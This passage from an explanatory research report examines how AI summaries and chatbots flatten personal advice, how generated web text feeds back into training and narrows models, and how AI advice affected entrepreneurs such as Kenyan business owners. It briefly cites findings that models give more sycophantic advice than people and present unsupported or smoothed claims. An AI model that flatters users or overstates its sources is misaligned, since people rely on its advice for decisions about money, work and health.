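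Suppose someone writes, "I quit with six months of savings and had to go back to work after four." An AI answer might turn this into "Make sure you have enough savings before you quit." The advice is reasonable, but readers can no longer see that it comes from one person, or that six months of savings wasn't enough for that person.

Counting personal words probably overstates how much personal experience is lost. A chatbot shouldn't write as if it had quit a job itself, but it could report that one person ran out of savings after four months. That would keep the experience without using "I", so it would not be counted.

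General chatbots may also be less exposed to Reddit's votes. When they had to search the web, the two OpenAI models cited Reddit only 7 times in 4,170 citations and relied much more on official sites, such as those of the US tax authority and the British health service. When searching was optional, one searched for 3.6% of the questions and the other for 20.0%, and they answered the rest from what they had learned in training.

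### Whether readers lose anything important

People often ask for a summary because they don't want to read the original, so a summary has to leave out some conditions. High-scoring comments are also often better than low-scoring ones, much as the best songs rarely did badly in the music experiment. A system that ignored votes would need another way to avoid jokes, insults and bad medical advice.

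The audit of Reddit Answers is also observational, because Goyal and colleagues couldn't change a comment's score or wording to see whether the system would still choose it. The system may choose high-scoring, formal comments because they answer the question more directly. To reduce this problem, the researchers repeated the analysis using only direct replies to the original post. The effect of score hardly changed (from 2.88 to 2.86), while the effect of formality fell from 49% to 33% and that of personal experience from 21% to 13%. These patterns are probably real, but nobody outside Reddit can say whether the system uses votes directly.

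Removing personal stories could improve advice. A vivid story can mislead, and people who know that examples are one-sided may still follow them, as the experiment with five startup founders showed. A general recommendation based on ten comments may be sounder than the most memorable of the ten. The harm comes when readers can't tell whether a recommendation rests on ten people's experience or one person's, and the audit didn't test whether not knowing this affects their decisions.

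### Which remedies have worked

The best-tested remedy is to have the model work from whole documents and tell it to match its claims to the evidence. Singha Roy and colleagues tested these two changes separately and then together.

| Share of conclusions that were materially smoothed | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web search | 29% | 61% |
| Instructions only | 26% | 44% |
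| Full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| Both | 12% | 25% |

The combination removed more than half of the problem for both models. The improved reports were 30% to 40% longer, which some readers would dislike. The content of the instructions also seems to matter, as does whether the model has the evidence to follow them, since merely telling models to avoid inaccuracies made most of them worse in the 2025 study.

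Giving the model opposing evidence may also help. The same researchers had the two models revise their reports using the evidence that the two search agents had found for and against each conclusion. Scores on an expert-written marking scheme rose by 4.4 points for Luna and 12.0 for Sonnet 5. They rose by 4.1 and 9.7 when the models were given the full documents instead, so most of the benefit may come from having more to read, whichever side it supports. In a UC San Diego study, none of 18 remedies for changes of tone and other errors worked across all the models and tasks.

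Showing sources does not ensure that a summary is faithful to them. The smoothed conclusions all came from reports with citations, and Reddit Answers links its quotations to the original comments. Goyal and colleagues used two automated checkers to compare 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers with the discussions. One checker flagged 28.8% of the claims as unsupported, the other flagged 11.0%, and both flagged 8.7%.

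Goyal and colleagues suggest that AI search should deliberately retrieve differing views, keep personal accounts recognisable, and show whether a recommendation has broad support or comes from a few people. They haven't tested these ideas. One test would be to give people facing the same decision either the original discussion, an ordinary AI answer, or an answer with these changes, and then compare what they decide and how well they understand where the advice came from.

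## What happens when generated advice returns to the training data

Some of the advice chatbots write ends up on web pages that companies use to train new models. Whether this makes the next model's advice narrower or bolder depends on how much of the training text comes from models and on who decides which answers to publish.

### How much of the web is generated

The most thorough estimate comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from 71 web snapshots by Common Crawl, the archive that many training corpora start from. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used the same archive for the Pew Research Center in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, used the Internet Archive to study only newly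 published websites. All three studies count text that a model edited as well as text that it wrote.

| Study | What it counted | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English-language pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, but only pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
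| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language websites, mid-2025 | 35% |

The gap between Pew's 10% and Visokay and colleagues' 32.8% is surprisingly large, since both teams relied mainly on the same detector and their samples were a month apart. Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detector's mistakes, which included missing about a quarter of fully generated English text in tests, but a similar correction would raise Pew's figure only to about 13%. Pew also used a stricter setting, which flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, when hardly anyone published generated text. The other team's setting flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022. Pew's setting probably missed more pages that a model had only lightly edited. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. Nobody seems to have worked out how much each difference matters,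 so the share for English-language pages could be anywhere from a tenth to a third.

The two figures of 35% agree partly by chance, because one describes websites that were new in mid-2025 and the other describes pages from any time since November 2022. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* also says in its methodology that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and these are not a random subset of the web.

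Marketing firms give higher numbers. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) cites Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, as reporting that 74% of new pages "include AI content". A page with one generated paragraph could count, so this figure is a poor measure of how much text comes from models.

Even the academic estimates don't distinguish between a founder who has a chatbot tidy up an honest account of a failure and a company that generates a thousand articles about following your passion, although only the founder adds any experience to the web. They also leave out most social media and short posts, where people give one another a lot of advice, and none of them measures advice separately.

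### Pages people publish and pages people read

Visokay and colleagues found the most AI text on websites that few others link to, such as those of dog walkers, roofing contractors and financial planners. They sorted websites into six tiers by PageRank and found AI text on 27.5% of pages in the least central tier, compared with 11.6% in the most central one, which includes Wikimedia and the European Union. The two least central tiers held 70.5% of pages and accounted for 78.8% of the growth in AI text since December 2021. AI text was also more common on .com addresses (29.5%) than on those of American universities and government bodies (about 6%).

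PageRank can be read as the share of time that someone following links at random would spend on a site. Weighting the tiers by PageRank instead of number of pages suggests that this person would see AI text roughly 15% to 21% of the time, somewhat less than the 24% of pages that contain it. But people don't follow links at random, and they also read generated text outside these pages. In a February 2026 survey, 60% of American adults said they ever read the AI summaries at the top of search results, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*.

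Crawlers copy pages whether or not anyone reads them, so what is published matters more for training than what is read. Corpus builders then discard most of the copied pages. Their filters may remove generated pages at a higher or lower rate than human-written ones, so the generated share of a training corpus could differ from the 24% share on the web.

AI text may already be making the web less varied in meaning and more positive in tone. The abstract by Dolezal and colleagues, quoted in FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026), reports evidence for both changes, but no significant evidence of lower factual accuracy or less variety of style. According to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, the study tested six common beliefs about AI text and found support only for the changes in meaning and tone. A more positive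 web might make a model trained on it more encouraging, but pages with a positive tone can still give good advice.

### Why rare content disappears first

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known in 2024 with experiments that trained each model on the previous model's output. *Context Collapse* describes how rare patterns first become scarcer while average performance still looks normal. Later the output narrows, and in extreme cases it turns into nonsense.

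Rare content disappears first because a sample can easily miss it. In the earlier example, a warning on one page in 5,000 had an 82% chance of disappearing when the next model learned from 1,000 generated pages. The chance is 37% for a warning on one page in 1,000 and 0.004% for a warning on one page in 100.

Common advice is much less likely to disappear by chance. In the founders example, 83% of the stories recommended boldness. If each model copied the proportions of its training text with only random error, that share would be as likely to fall as to rise. With 1,000 pages per round, it would typically move by about 1 percentage point in one round and 12 points over 100 rounds. With a million pages per round, it would typically move by less than half a point over 100 rounds. Chance alone could remove an unusual warning about loans fairly quickly, but it would take a very long time to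 make every story in a large corpus recommend boldness.

Real models don't copy proportions exactly, so they can lose variety faster. Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, trained chains of GPT-2 models on one another's output, starting from Wikipedia articles or Shakespeare. The proportion of distinct word pairs fell from 0.68 to 0.38. Using generated text from several models instead of one helped slightly when all the training text was generated, and not at all when half of it was. The share of generated text mattered much more than the number of models that wrote it. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and today's models may lose variety at a different rate.

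### What changes when old text stays

In these chains, each new corpus replaces the last one. On the web, old pages mostly stay online, and archives keep copies of many that don't. Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied this case in 2024. According to Wang's summary, they found that keeping the original data can slow collapse but does not always prevent it. *Context Collapse* proves that two simple statistical models, one that fits a line and one that fits a bell curve, collapse unless the data grow fast enough or the old data remain.

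The founders example shows why keeping old text helps so much. If a collection starts with 1,000 human pages and each round adds 1,000 generated ones without removing any, the first generated batch makes up half of the collection when it arrives, the second makes up a third, and so on. A random error therefore has less effect the later its batch arrives.

If *p* is the original share of bold advice, one round of replacement adds *p*(1 − *p*)/1000 to the variance of the share. With accumulation, all future rounds together add at most that amount multiplied by 1/2² + 1/3² + 1/4² + …, which is about 0.645. Endless rounds of accumulation would therefore disturb the share less than a single round of replacement. The share would typically stay within about 1 point of where it started, whereas 100 rounds of replacement would typically move it by 12 points.

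Adding generated text to the original pages without replacing them also keeps the rare warning in the collection. But if later models stop producing the warning, it becomes a shrinking share of the collection, and models trained on it may rarely mention the warning.

Research in 2026 has mostly been theoretical. In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) describe a game in which a generator receives examples from an unknown language and must eventually produce only new, valid sentences. An opponent may mix the generator's earlier output, including its mistakes, into the examples. The added output does no harm if some fixed number of examples is enough for every language in the set. If the number needed can differ between languages, the opponent can sometimes make the task impossible. These results concern whether a model can still produce valid text, not how varied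 that text is, so they bear only indirectly on advice. Racca and colleagues say the extent of model collapse is debated, but they read the evidence as showing gradual decline when good data run short.

Wang also modelled generated text as an infection that passes between corpora and models. The infection persists if each case causes more than one other on average. In Wang's three scenarios, each case causes an average of 1.1, 2.6 or 6.6 others, so the infection persists in all three. But the scenarios use rough guesses, such as the share of platforms that remove generated text. In the most optimistic scenario, raising the monthly removal rate from 20% to 25% would bring the average just below 1. Wang calls the scenarios illustrative, and they don't establish whether the real web is above or below the threshold.

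### When people choose which answers come back

People choose which generated pages to post, share and upvote, but the simplest version of model collapse assumes that every page is equally likely to reach the next model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically what happens when a new model learns from these choices, a process called curated retraining. Their example is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each request. Users choose one to enlarge, and a public dataset of Midjourney images contains only the enlarged pictures.

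Their simplest version repeats three steps:

1. The current model produces *K* candidates.
2. A person picks one. If *r*(*x*) measures how much people like candidate *x*, the chance of picking it is e^r(x) divided by the sum of e^r for all *K* candidates.
3. A new model learns only from the candidates that people picked, and takes the place of the old one.

As *K* becomes very large, the new probability of an item approaches a simple formula:

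p_new(x) = p_old(x) × e^r(x) / (average of e^r under the old model)

Suppose e^r is 2 for bold advice and 1 for cautious advice. A person who is offered one answer of each kind would then pick the bold one two-thirds of the time. The model starts with a bold share of 5/6, or 83%, as in the founders' stories. The average of e^r is 5/6 × 2 + 1/6 × 1, or 11/6, so the new bold share is (5/6 × 2) / (11/6), or 10/11. Each round doubles the odds that the model's advice is bold.

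| Round | Odds of bold advice | Bold share, picked answers only | Bold share, half original human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 to 1 | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% | 87.1% |
| 2 | 20 to 1 | 95.2% | 88.2% |
| 3 | 40 to 1 | 97.6% | 88.5% |
| In the long run | No limit | 100% | 88.7% |

The odds in the second column apply only to a model trained solely on picked answers. After three rounds, one in 41 of its answers is cautious. Ferbach and colleagues prove that such a model ends up producing only the best-liked items it could produce at the start. They also show that *t* rounds have the same effect as one round of preference tuning with β equal to 1/*t*, so each round weakens the pull towards the original model.

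Curated retraining favours what people like, even if it starts out rare, whereas sharpening within a single training run favours whatever is already common. If people liked cautious advice twice as much as bold advice, three rounds of retraining would reduce the odds of bold advice from 5:1 to 0.625:1, and most answers would be cautious. Retraining would therefore worsen survivorship bias only if people preferred to pass on the bold answers. That is plausible for advice about startups but not certain, because negative words attracted clicks in the headline experiments.

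The example uses an arbitrary value of 2 and generously assumes that people's tastes never change and that each new model copies the picked answers perfectly. A large *K* also makes the bold share grow faster. If people chose between only two answers at a time, the bold share would reach 94.1% after three rounds instead of 97.6%.

For chatbots, however, the formula may be more realistic than the very large *K* suggests. A user usually gets one answer and decides whether to post it. If people are twice as likely to post a bold answer as a cautious one, the posted answers follow the formula exactly, even though nobody compared many candidates. The experiments by Ferbach and colleagues used artificial data and small pictures, so they don't show how well the formula describes text.

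### How much human text it takes

The last column of the table assumes that half of each round's training data is the original human text and half is picked answers. If *s* is the current bold share, the next one is:

s_new = ½ × 5/6 + ½ × 2s/(1 + s)

The first part is the human half, which is always 5/6 bold, and the second is the formula for picked answers. The bold share stops changing when *s* and s_new are equal, which gives s² − (5/12)s − 5/12 = 0 and *s* = 88.7%. The same calculation works for other mixtures.

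| Original human text in each round | Bold share in the long run |
|---|---|
| 100% | 83.3% |
| 75% | 85.6% |
| 50% | 88.7% |
| 25% | 93.2% |
| 10% | 96.9% |
| None | 100% |

A training corpus with the same proportion of AI text as the web in August 2026 would be close to the 75% row, if edited pages counted as fully generated. The loop would then add only about 2 percentage points to the bold share, even though the example assumes that people strongly prefer bold answers. For now, the bias in the human text looks like a much bigger problem than what the loop adds. That could change if the share of AI text keeps growing by 8 percentage points a year, its average rate since January 2025.

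Fresh human text is often suggested as a remedy for model collapse, and the table shows why it helps. But more text from successful founders can only bring the share of bold advice back to 83%. If the human half were instead split evenly between bold and cautious advice, the long-run share would fall to 64%, well below that of a corpus made entirely of the original stories. A developer who wanted more balanced advice would therefore gain more from finding the missing accounts than from collecting more of the usual ones.

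Human text also makes the process less sensitive to small differences in people's preferences. If people liked cautious advice 1% more and the training data contained no human text, bold advice would lose its majority after about 160 rounds and eventually disappear. If half the data were human text, the same preference would leave the share of bold advice at about 83.2%.

### When readers disagree

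The basic version assumes that everyone has the same tastes. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) allows tastes to differ. It shows that, for a large number of candidates, the formula still holds if an average, Q(x), replaces e^r(x). It also proves that retraining without human or other reference data is unstable under small changes in people's preferences, and that mixing in enough reference data makes the process stable. When people choose among a limited number of candidates, *K*, the proof requires reference data to make up more than 1 − 1/*K* of the total, which is more than half when there are two candidates.

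Averaging can hide a lot of disagreement. Suppose half the readers value bold advice at 3.5 and the other half at 0.5, while everyone values cautious advice at 1. The average for bold advice is 2, so the odds double each round as before, even though half the readers prefer caution. Enthusiasts have more influence because they post much more of what they like.

That result depends on whether people compare answers or simply decide which ones to pass on. Zhao and colleagues vary taste independently for each candidate, as if a different person had judged each one. This suits a forum where each user decides whether to post a single answer, but not a person with consistent tastes who compares many answers. If people chose that second way, the enthusiasts would pick a bold answer 94.6% of the time and the cautious readers 71.4%. The average would be 83.0%, almost the same as the starting share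 of 83.3%.

### When people write like the models

Generated advice can also return to the training data through people who repeat it in their own writing. A founder might adopt a chatbot's advice about when to resign and repeat it in a blog post written without AI. Filters for generated text would probably miss that post, and a corpus builder would count it as new human writing.

Some evidence suggests that writing is changing. Bestvater and colleagues found that dashes were about twice as common on web pages as in 2023, and that phrases such as "it's not just X, it's Y" were nearly three times as common. But their counts include generated pages, so people may not have changed how they write. The review by Sourati and colleagues cites evidence that writing on Reddit and in scientific journals has become less varied in style, but this evidence has the same problem. The review also cites earlier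 research on how people match one another's tone, which suggests that reading generated text could affect even people who never use a chatbot.

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, present a mathematical model in which writers gradually move towards a mixture of their own preferred style and that of a shared language model. Suppose one writer prefers to use a certain phrase in 10% of paragraphs and another in 50%, while the language model uses it in 80%. If both writers give equal weight to their own preference and the model's, they end up at 45% and 65%, which narrows the gap between them from 40 percentage points to 20.

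Now suppose developers keep retraining the language model on what the two people write. The model moves to their average preference, 30%, and the writers end up at 20% and 40%. The gap is still 20 points, so retraining has changed the style they move toward without making them any more alike. They became more alike because they gave weight to the model, and they would become identical only if they gave up their own preferences entirely. Thejaswi and colleagues also find that models tailored to each writer can preserve more variety.

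Their work concerns style, and opinions may spread differently. If opinions spread the same way, human text protects less against curated retraining than the earlier calculation suggests. In the founders example with half human text, if people's own advice moved halfway from the original share towards the model's, the bold share would settle at 91.5% instead of 88.7%. Removing generated pages would not undo the change in people's own advice.

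### When models prefer generated text

Generated advice would also spread faster if the systems that select text preferred it. In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) showed models a person's description and a model's description of the same product and asked which to choose. GPT-4 chose its own description 88% of the time, while human research assistants chose it only 28% of the time. The difference was smaller for scientific papers, where GPT-4 chose the paper with its own abstract 77% of the time and people chose it 60% of the time. Laurito and colleagues consider the result for papers inconclusive because the generated abstracts may have been better.

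GPT-4 also chose the product shown first about 75% of the time. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, so the order can't explain the preference for generated text, though it may have made that preference look smaller than it was. But the models are old, only a few assistants took part, and the experiment involved no search engine. An AI search system with the same preference would quote generated pages more often. A system that ranks pages by links would show them less often, since the least linked sites have the most AI text.

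Some training filters may favour generated text too. DCLM's filter, for instance, was trained partly on model-written examples, so it might score pages higher when they read like a chatbot's answers. The studies describing these filters don't report whether this happens, but anyone could check by running an AI detector on a sample of web pages before and after filtering.

Recommendation systems can create a similar loop without publishing any text. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) argues from theory that when people follow an AI system's suggestions and the platform retrains the system on their choices, recommendations can become more concentrated, and niche items can disappear first. A chatbot company that trains its model on the answers users liked could have this problem even if it never used a web page written after 2021.

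### Whether the loop has narrowed a deployed model

No published study appears to show that a model in public use has become narrower because generated text from the web entered its training data. Newer models tend to repeat themselves more than older ones, but changes in post-training could explain that, and the studies that found the trend did not trace it to the web.

Developers also filter the text they collect before training on it. According to Racca and colleagues, they respond to the risk with data cleaning, watermarks on generated text, rules about its use or, in some cases, "blissful ignorance". The largest companies publish little about what they do, so outsiders can't judge how well it works. Generated text is also difficult to remove. In a corpus with the same share of AI text as English-only web pages (32.8%), a filter as accurate as the main detector in the study by Visokay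 and colleagues would reduce that share to about 12%, but it would also remove 4.5% of the human pages.

Developers also add a lot of generated text on purpose. They can choose which model writes it, check the answers and discard the bad ones, so it may improve a new model's abilities. It can still reduce variety, as happened when the Think version of Olmo 3 learned from two other models' answers. But the developers selected those answers themselves rather than collecting them from the web.

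The open tools behind Olmo 3 and DCLM would allow a fairly direct test of the loop. Researchers could train three versions of the same model, one on pages from 2021, one on pages from 2026, and one on pages from 2026 without those that a detector flags as generated. All three would need the same filters, amount of text and post-training. The researchers would then ask each version the same questions about jobs, money and health, and compare how varied the recommendations were and how often they included conditions. If the 2026 version that included flagged pages gave narrower advice than both of the others, generated text would be a likely cause. If both 2026 versions gave narrower advice than the 2021 version, the cause could be generated text that the detector missed, people who had begun to write like the models, or a change in what people write about.

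## What people gain and lose from the advice they receive

The benefit of a chatbot depends on what it replaces, because even biased or repetitive advice can leave someone better off than worse advice or none. The would-be founder could have read the first page of search results, bought a bestseller, asked a friend or paid a professional, and each of these sources has its own survivorship bias.

| Alternative | Who is likely to be missing | What it offers that a chatbot may not |
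|---|---|---|
| Search page | Founders who never wrote about a failure, or whose pages rank low | Readers can check who wrote each page |
| Bestseller | People whose plans failed, since few publishers want their advice | Room for the details of one case |
| Friend | Everyone outside a small circle of acquaintances | Knowledge of the person's savings, family and habits |
| Professional | Former clients who went out of business and stopped calling | Experience of many cases, and some responsibility for mistakes |

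*Tailored to you* cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to a model for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. It also cites a comparison by Cheng and colleagues that found models' advice more sycophantic than advice crowdsourced from people. But people don't follow a model's advice blindly. In another experiment the paper cites, they adopted moral advice less often when the model justified it badly.

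### Variety compared with a web search

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) compared the variety of claims in models' answers with the variety on web pages. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests for information on each of 155 topics, such as democracy, nuclear weapons and the Berlin Wall. A language model split the answers into 70 million claims, and software grouped the claims that meant the same thing.

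The researchers then calculated exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*), where *p* is the share of claims in each group. The result is the number of equally common claims that would give the same variety. A model that gave four pieces of advice equally often would score 4. If it gave one of them 70% of the time and the others 10% each, it would score about 2.6.

For comparison, Wright and colleagues took the claims from up to 40 top Google results for each topic. Search scored 3,110 on average, 18.7% more than the best model, GPT-5, which scored 2,621. The true gap is probably larger, because the search sample was less complete than the models' samples and the method only partly corrected for this.

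In a statistical analysis of all the models, answers based on retrieved web pages scored about 1,600, compared with about 940 for answers from training alone. The benefit varied by country and was larger for topics connected with the United States, where the researchers had run their searches. Without retrieval, the models' claims matched English Wikipedia better than the local-language version for five of eight countries, and matched the local-language version better for none.

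Newer models gave more varied claims than older ones in every family except Qwen. This need not conflict with evidence that newer models repeat themselves more, because the studies measured different things. A model could recommend saving first every time and still mention a wider range of facts. Larger models gave less varied claims than smaller ones, and Wright and colleagues suspect this is because larger models memorise more.

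People deciding whether to resign rarely read 40 pages or ask a chatbot the same question in 200 ways. A fairer comparison would set a single answer against the two or three pages a person would actually open. The score also counts every distinct claim, including false ones. Forty pages by successful founders could contain hundreds of different claims without describing a single company that closed.

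### A trial with Kenyan business owners

Few studies have followed what happens to people after they take a model's advice. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) did this with 640 small business owners in Kenya. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had run the business for a year. The businesses included fast-food joints, poultry farms and shops offering internet access, and most made a monthly profit of $15 to $340.

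The researchers randomly gave 322 of the owners a GPT-4 assistant that answered through WhatsApp. It replied to each question with three to five suggestions, and owners could ask it to explain them further. The other 318 received guides to running a small business. Owners rarely use such guides, and only one of the 640 later mentioned one, so the experiment mostly compares AI advice with no advice and can't show whether a human adviser would have done better.

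All the owners reported their revenue and profit in surveys over the next two months. According to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the assistant had no detectable effect on average. But businesses that had performed below the median did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those above the median may have done over 15% better.

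The harm to weaker businesses is better established than the benefit to stronger ones. After the researchers corrected for testing several effects, the p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if the assistant had no effect) was 0.02 for the harm and 0.09 for the benefit. They had also planned the comparison between the two groups before they had the results, which makes a chance finding less likely.

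### Whether generic advice explains the split

Otis and colleagues found little sign that the weaker businesses received worse advice than the stronger ones. Owners in both groups asked about similar subjects and received a median of 15 suggestions. A program trained to predict which group an owner belonged to did no better than guessing, whether it used the owner's questions or the assistant's answers.

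Many of the suggestions were generic, and the most common headings included "Community Engagement", "Market Research" and "Loyalty Program". Both groups received such advice, so its generic nature alone can't explain why one group lost money and the other may have gained.

Owners of stronger businesses reported making more specific changes than owners of weaker ones. One had found another source of power for blackouts, and another had started renting out gaming accessories in an internet café. Owners of weaker businesses turned more often to discounts and advertising. In the published appendix, Otis and colleagues report that 41% of weaker businesses without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising, and that the assistant raised this share by 12 percentage points.

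Otis and colleagues conclude that owners of weaker businesses chose generic advice that didn't suit them. This is plausible, but in the same table, 55% of the stronger businesses without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising, a slightly higher share than among weaker businesses with it. Discounts and advertising can't be bad for every business, so the harm must depend on how owners used them or on the state of the business.

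Advice to offer a discount could be good for one shop and ruinous for another that follows it in the same way, because their profit margins differ. Suppose two shops sell an item for 100 shillings, and it costs one of them 90 and the other 60. A discount of 5 shillings halves the first shop's profit per item, so it has to sell twice as many to earn the same. The second shop needs to sell only 14% more.

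The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the researchers randomly assigned access to the assistant but not the advice it gave. A follow-up could give some owners the usual suggestions and others the same suggestions with a condition attached, such as "only if you make at least 30 shillings on each item". If the added conditions removed the losses, missing conditions would be a likely cause. If the losses remained, researchers could look more closely at the owners' choices or resources.

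### Where AI help matched or beat human help

Other experiments have found clearer benefits, mostly for narrower tasks. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (Lu, Zhao and Zheng, 2026) reviews 112 studies on entrepreneurs and related kinds of work. In one, outside judges rated business ideas from people working with AI above ideas from people alone. In another, people who used AI had more creative ideas than people who used a web search or no technology.

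In a field experiment on product innovation by Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, people who worked alone with AI produced solutions about as good as those of two-person teams without it. Research staff without AI tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but both groups combined the two when they used AI. A chatbot might therefore give someone starting a business alone some of what a partner from another field would contribute.

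These studies rated ideas, though, and a highly rated idea can still lose money. Likewise, the models that beat managers and investors at predicting ventures' results were not tested on carrying out a plan.

According to Lu and colleagues, AI tends to help less creative and less expert people most with creative work, which also differs from the Kenyan result. A writer can easily discard a poor suggestion for a story and lose only a few minutes, but a business owner has to decide which of 15 suggestions to try and may not learn for weeks that one was a mistake.

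### Better individual work, less variety overall

Help that improves each person's work can also make everyone's work more alike. In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, people wrote short stories with or without ideas from AI. Readers found the stories written with AI's ideas more creative, but those stories also resembled one another more.

A writer has no reason to notice this loss of variety. Suppose a model suggests a story about a lighthouse keeper, which is more interesting than the writer's own idea. Using the suggestion improves that writer's story, whatever anyone else writes. But if 50 other writers also improve their stories by using a similar suggestion, the whole collection contains 51 similar stories about lighthouse keepers.

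Later studies have found the same pattern in other kinds of work. One, described by Lu and colleagues, followed more than 50,000 digital artists and over four million artworks, and found that artists' works became more alike on average in subject and style after they adopted AI image generators. In a separate experiment, people produced more ideas with AI than with a deck of cards meant to prompt creativity, but different people's ideas overlapped more. Both groups had a creative aid, so simply having one doesn't explain the greater overlap.

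For startups, the largest study is by Cheng and Gao (2026), who analysed 291,314 launches on the website Product Hunt. After ChatGPT's release, the share of distinctive launches fell from 25% to 16%. ChatGPT also created a new market, so the share may have fallen because thousands of founders rushed to build similar AI products, not because they took their ideas from chatbots. But the fall was larger in categories where AI could more easily help people find ideas, which suggests that the advice itself had some effect.

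### One good tip for 100 people

Similar ideas cost founders money when the founders compete for the same customers. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan made this argument more generally about shared algorithms. As Thejaswi and colleagues summarise it, people who rely on the same algorithmic advice can each benefit even though the total benefit to everyone falls.

Suppose 100 people in a town each earn 50 a day in ordinary jobs. A chatbot correctly points out that nobody sells breakfast near the station, where sellers could make a total profit of 1,500 a day from commuters. The sellers split this equally, however many there are.

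| People who follow the tip | Daily earnings of each seller | Daily earnings of all 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5,000 |
| 1 | 1,500 | 6,450 |
| 10 | 150 | 6,000 |
| 30 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 15 | 1,500 |

The eleventh person to follow the tip earns 136 instead of 50, so following it is a good decision. But the sellers as a group earn no more than before, and the town loses the 50 that this person used to earn. By the thirtieth follower, the whole gain has disappeared, although nobody has made a mistake. If all 100 follow the tip, everyone is worse off than before, and it has become bad advice even though every fact in it was correct.

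The example exaggerates the loss because it assumes that commuters gain nothing from having more sellers to choose from. People would also notice a crowded station and go elsewhere. How much is lost in practice depends on the market. In markets that match people with places, such as applicants with jobs, Thejaswi and colleagues cite a later proof that the loss is at most half of the best possible total.

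Survivorship bias could keep a model from learning that advice has stopped working. Someone who got rich by being the first to sell breakfast at a station has a reason to write about it, and the story stays online after the station fills up with other sellers. The people who arrived too late have less reason to write, so later readers may learn that selling breakfast made someone rich but not that the opportunity has gone.

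Crowding depends on where the people who receive the same advice live and work. In the Kenyan experiment, "Poultry Farming" was one of the assistant's most common suggestions, appearing 42 times. The owners were spread over much of the country, so they would rarely have competed with one another. If they had all lived in one town, the same suggestion might have lowered the price of eggs.

Using several companies' models might spread people across more options, but only partly. In their study of which papers models cite, Alemohammad and colleagues calculated that even the best mixture of the 11 models kept 55% of the excess concentration. A chatbot could help more by warning users that many people may be getting the same tip, or by offering different users different options of about equal quality.

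### Whether shared knowledge could shrink

"Knowledge collapse" is a human counterpart to model collapse in which people draw on a shrinking range of information even if older sources still exist. Andrew Peterson introduced the idea with a simulation in *AI and the problem of knowledge collapse* (2025).

In the simulation, people choose between ordinary research and a cheaper, AI-assisted process that mostly returns common knowledge. Each person weighs the price against their own expected gain. *How AI Might Be Recycling—and Shrinking—Knowledge*, a reprint of part of the paper, explains that the public's view of the truth is based on the 100 most recent samples. If most people choose the cheaper option, rare knowledge disappears from those samples and later generations start without it.

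Peterson measured the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0, a perfect match, to 1, no overlap. *The Danger of AI-Generated Information*, another reprint, reports that after nine generations the gap was 0.09 when AI offered no discount, 0.22 when it was 20% cheaper and 0.40 when it was 50% cheaper. The Decoder notes that the loss is smaller if people see enough value in seeking out varied sources.

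The simulation assumes that AI answers are narrow and that older findings drop out of public knowledge, so it can't show that either is true. Narrowing can also happen without AI. *RAG Collapse* (2026) points out that writers who all rely on Google's top results produce similar articles, but adds that AI makes such articles much cheaper to write.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, propose a different mechanism, in which accurate advice causes the loss. Their model distinguishes general knowledge, such as how business loans work, from knowledge of one's own case, such as how much one can afford to repay. It works as follows:

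1. A good decision needs both kinds of knowledge. Knowing only one's own case is worth nothing.
2. People who research a decision learn about their own case and, as a by-product, add a little to general knowledge that others can use.
3. AI gives people good advice about their own case, so they do less research.
4. Less research adds less to general knowledge, which gradually goes out of date as the world changes.
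5. With less general knowledge, research is less rewarding, so people do even less of it.

The central equation follows the precision of general knowledge, *X*, where a higher number means more accurate knowledge:

X_next = 1 / (D + 1/(X + E))

Here *E* is what people's research adds, and *D* is how quickly the world changes. If *D* is 0.1 and both *X* and *E* are 5, then *X* stays at 5. If AI leads people to do less research and *E* falls to 2, *X* drops to 4.1 in the next period and eventually settles at about 3.6. Knowledge disappears altogether only if *E* keeps falling as *X* falls.

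In the model, general knowledge can disappear only if effort is very sensitive to its reward, with an elasticity above 4. At an elasticity of 4, a 10% fall in the reward would cut effort by about 34%. Above that threshold, general knowledge can still survive if the AI is not too accurate and society starts with enough of it. If the AI becomes accurate enough, general knowledge disappears however much society starts with.

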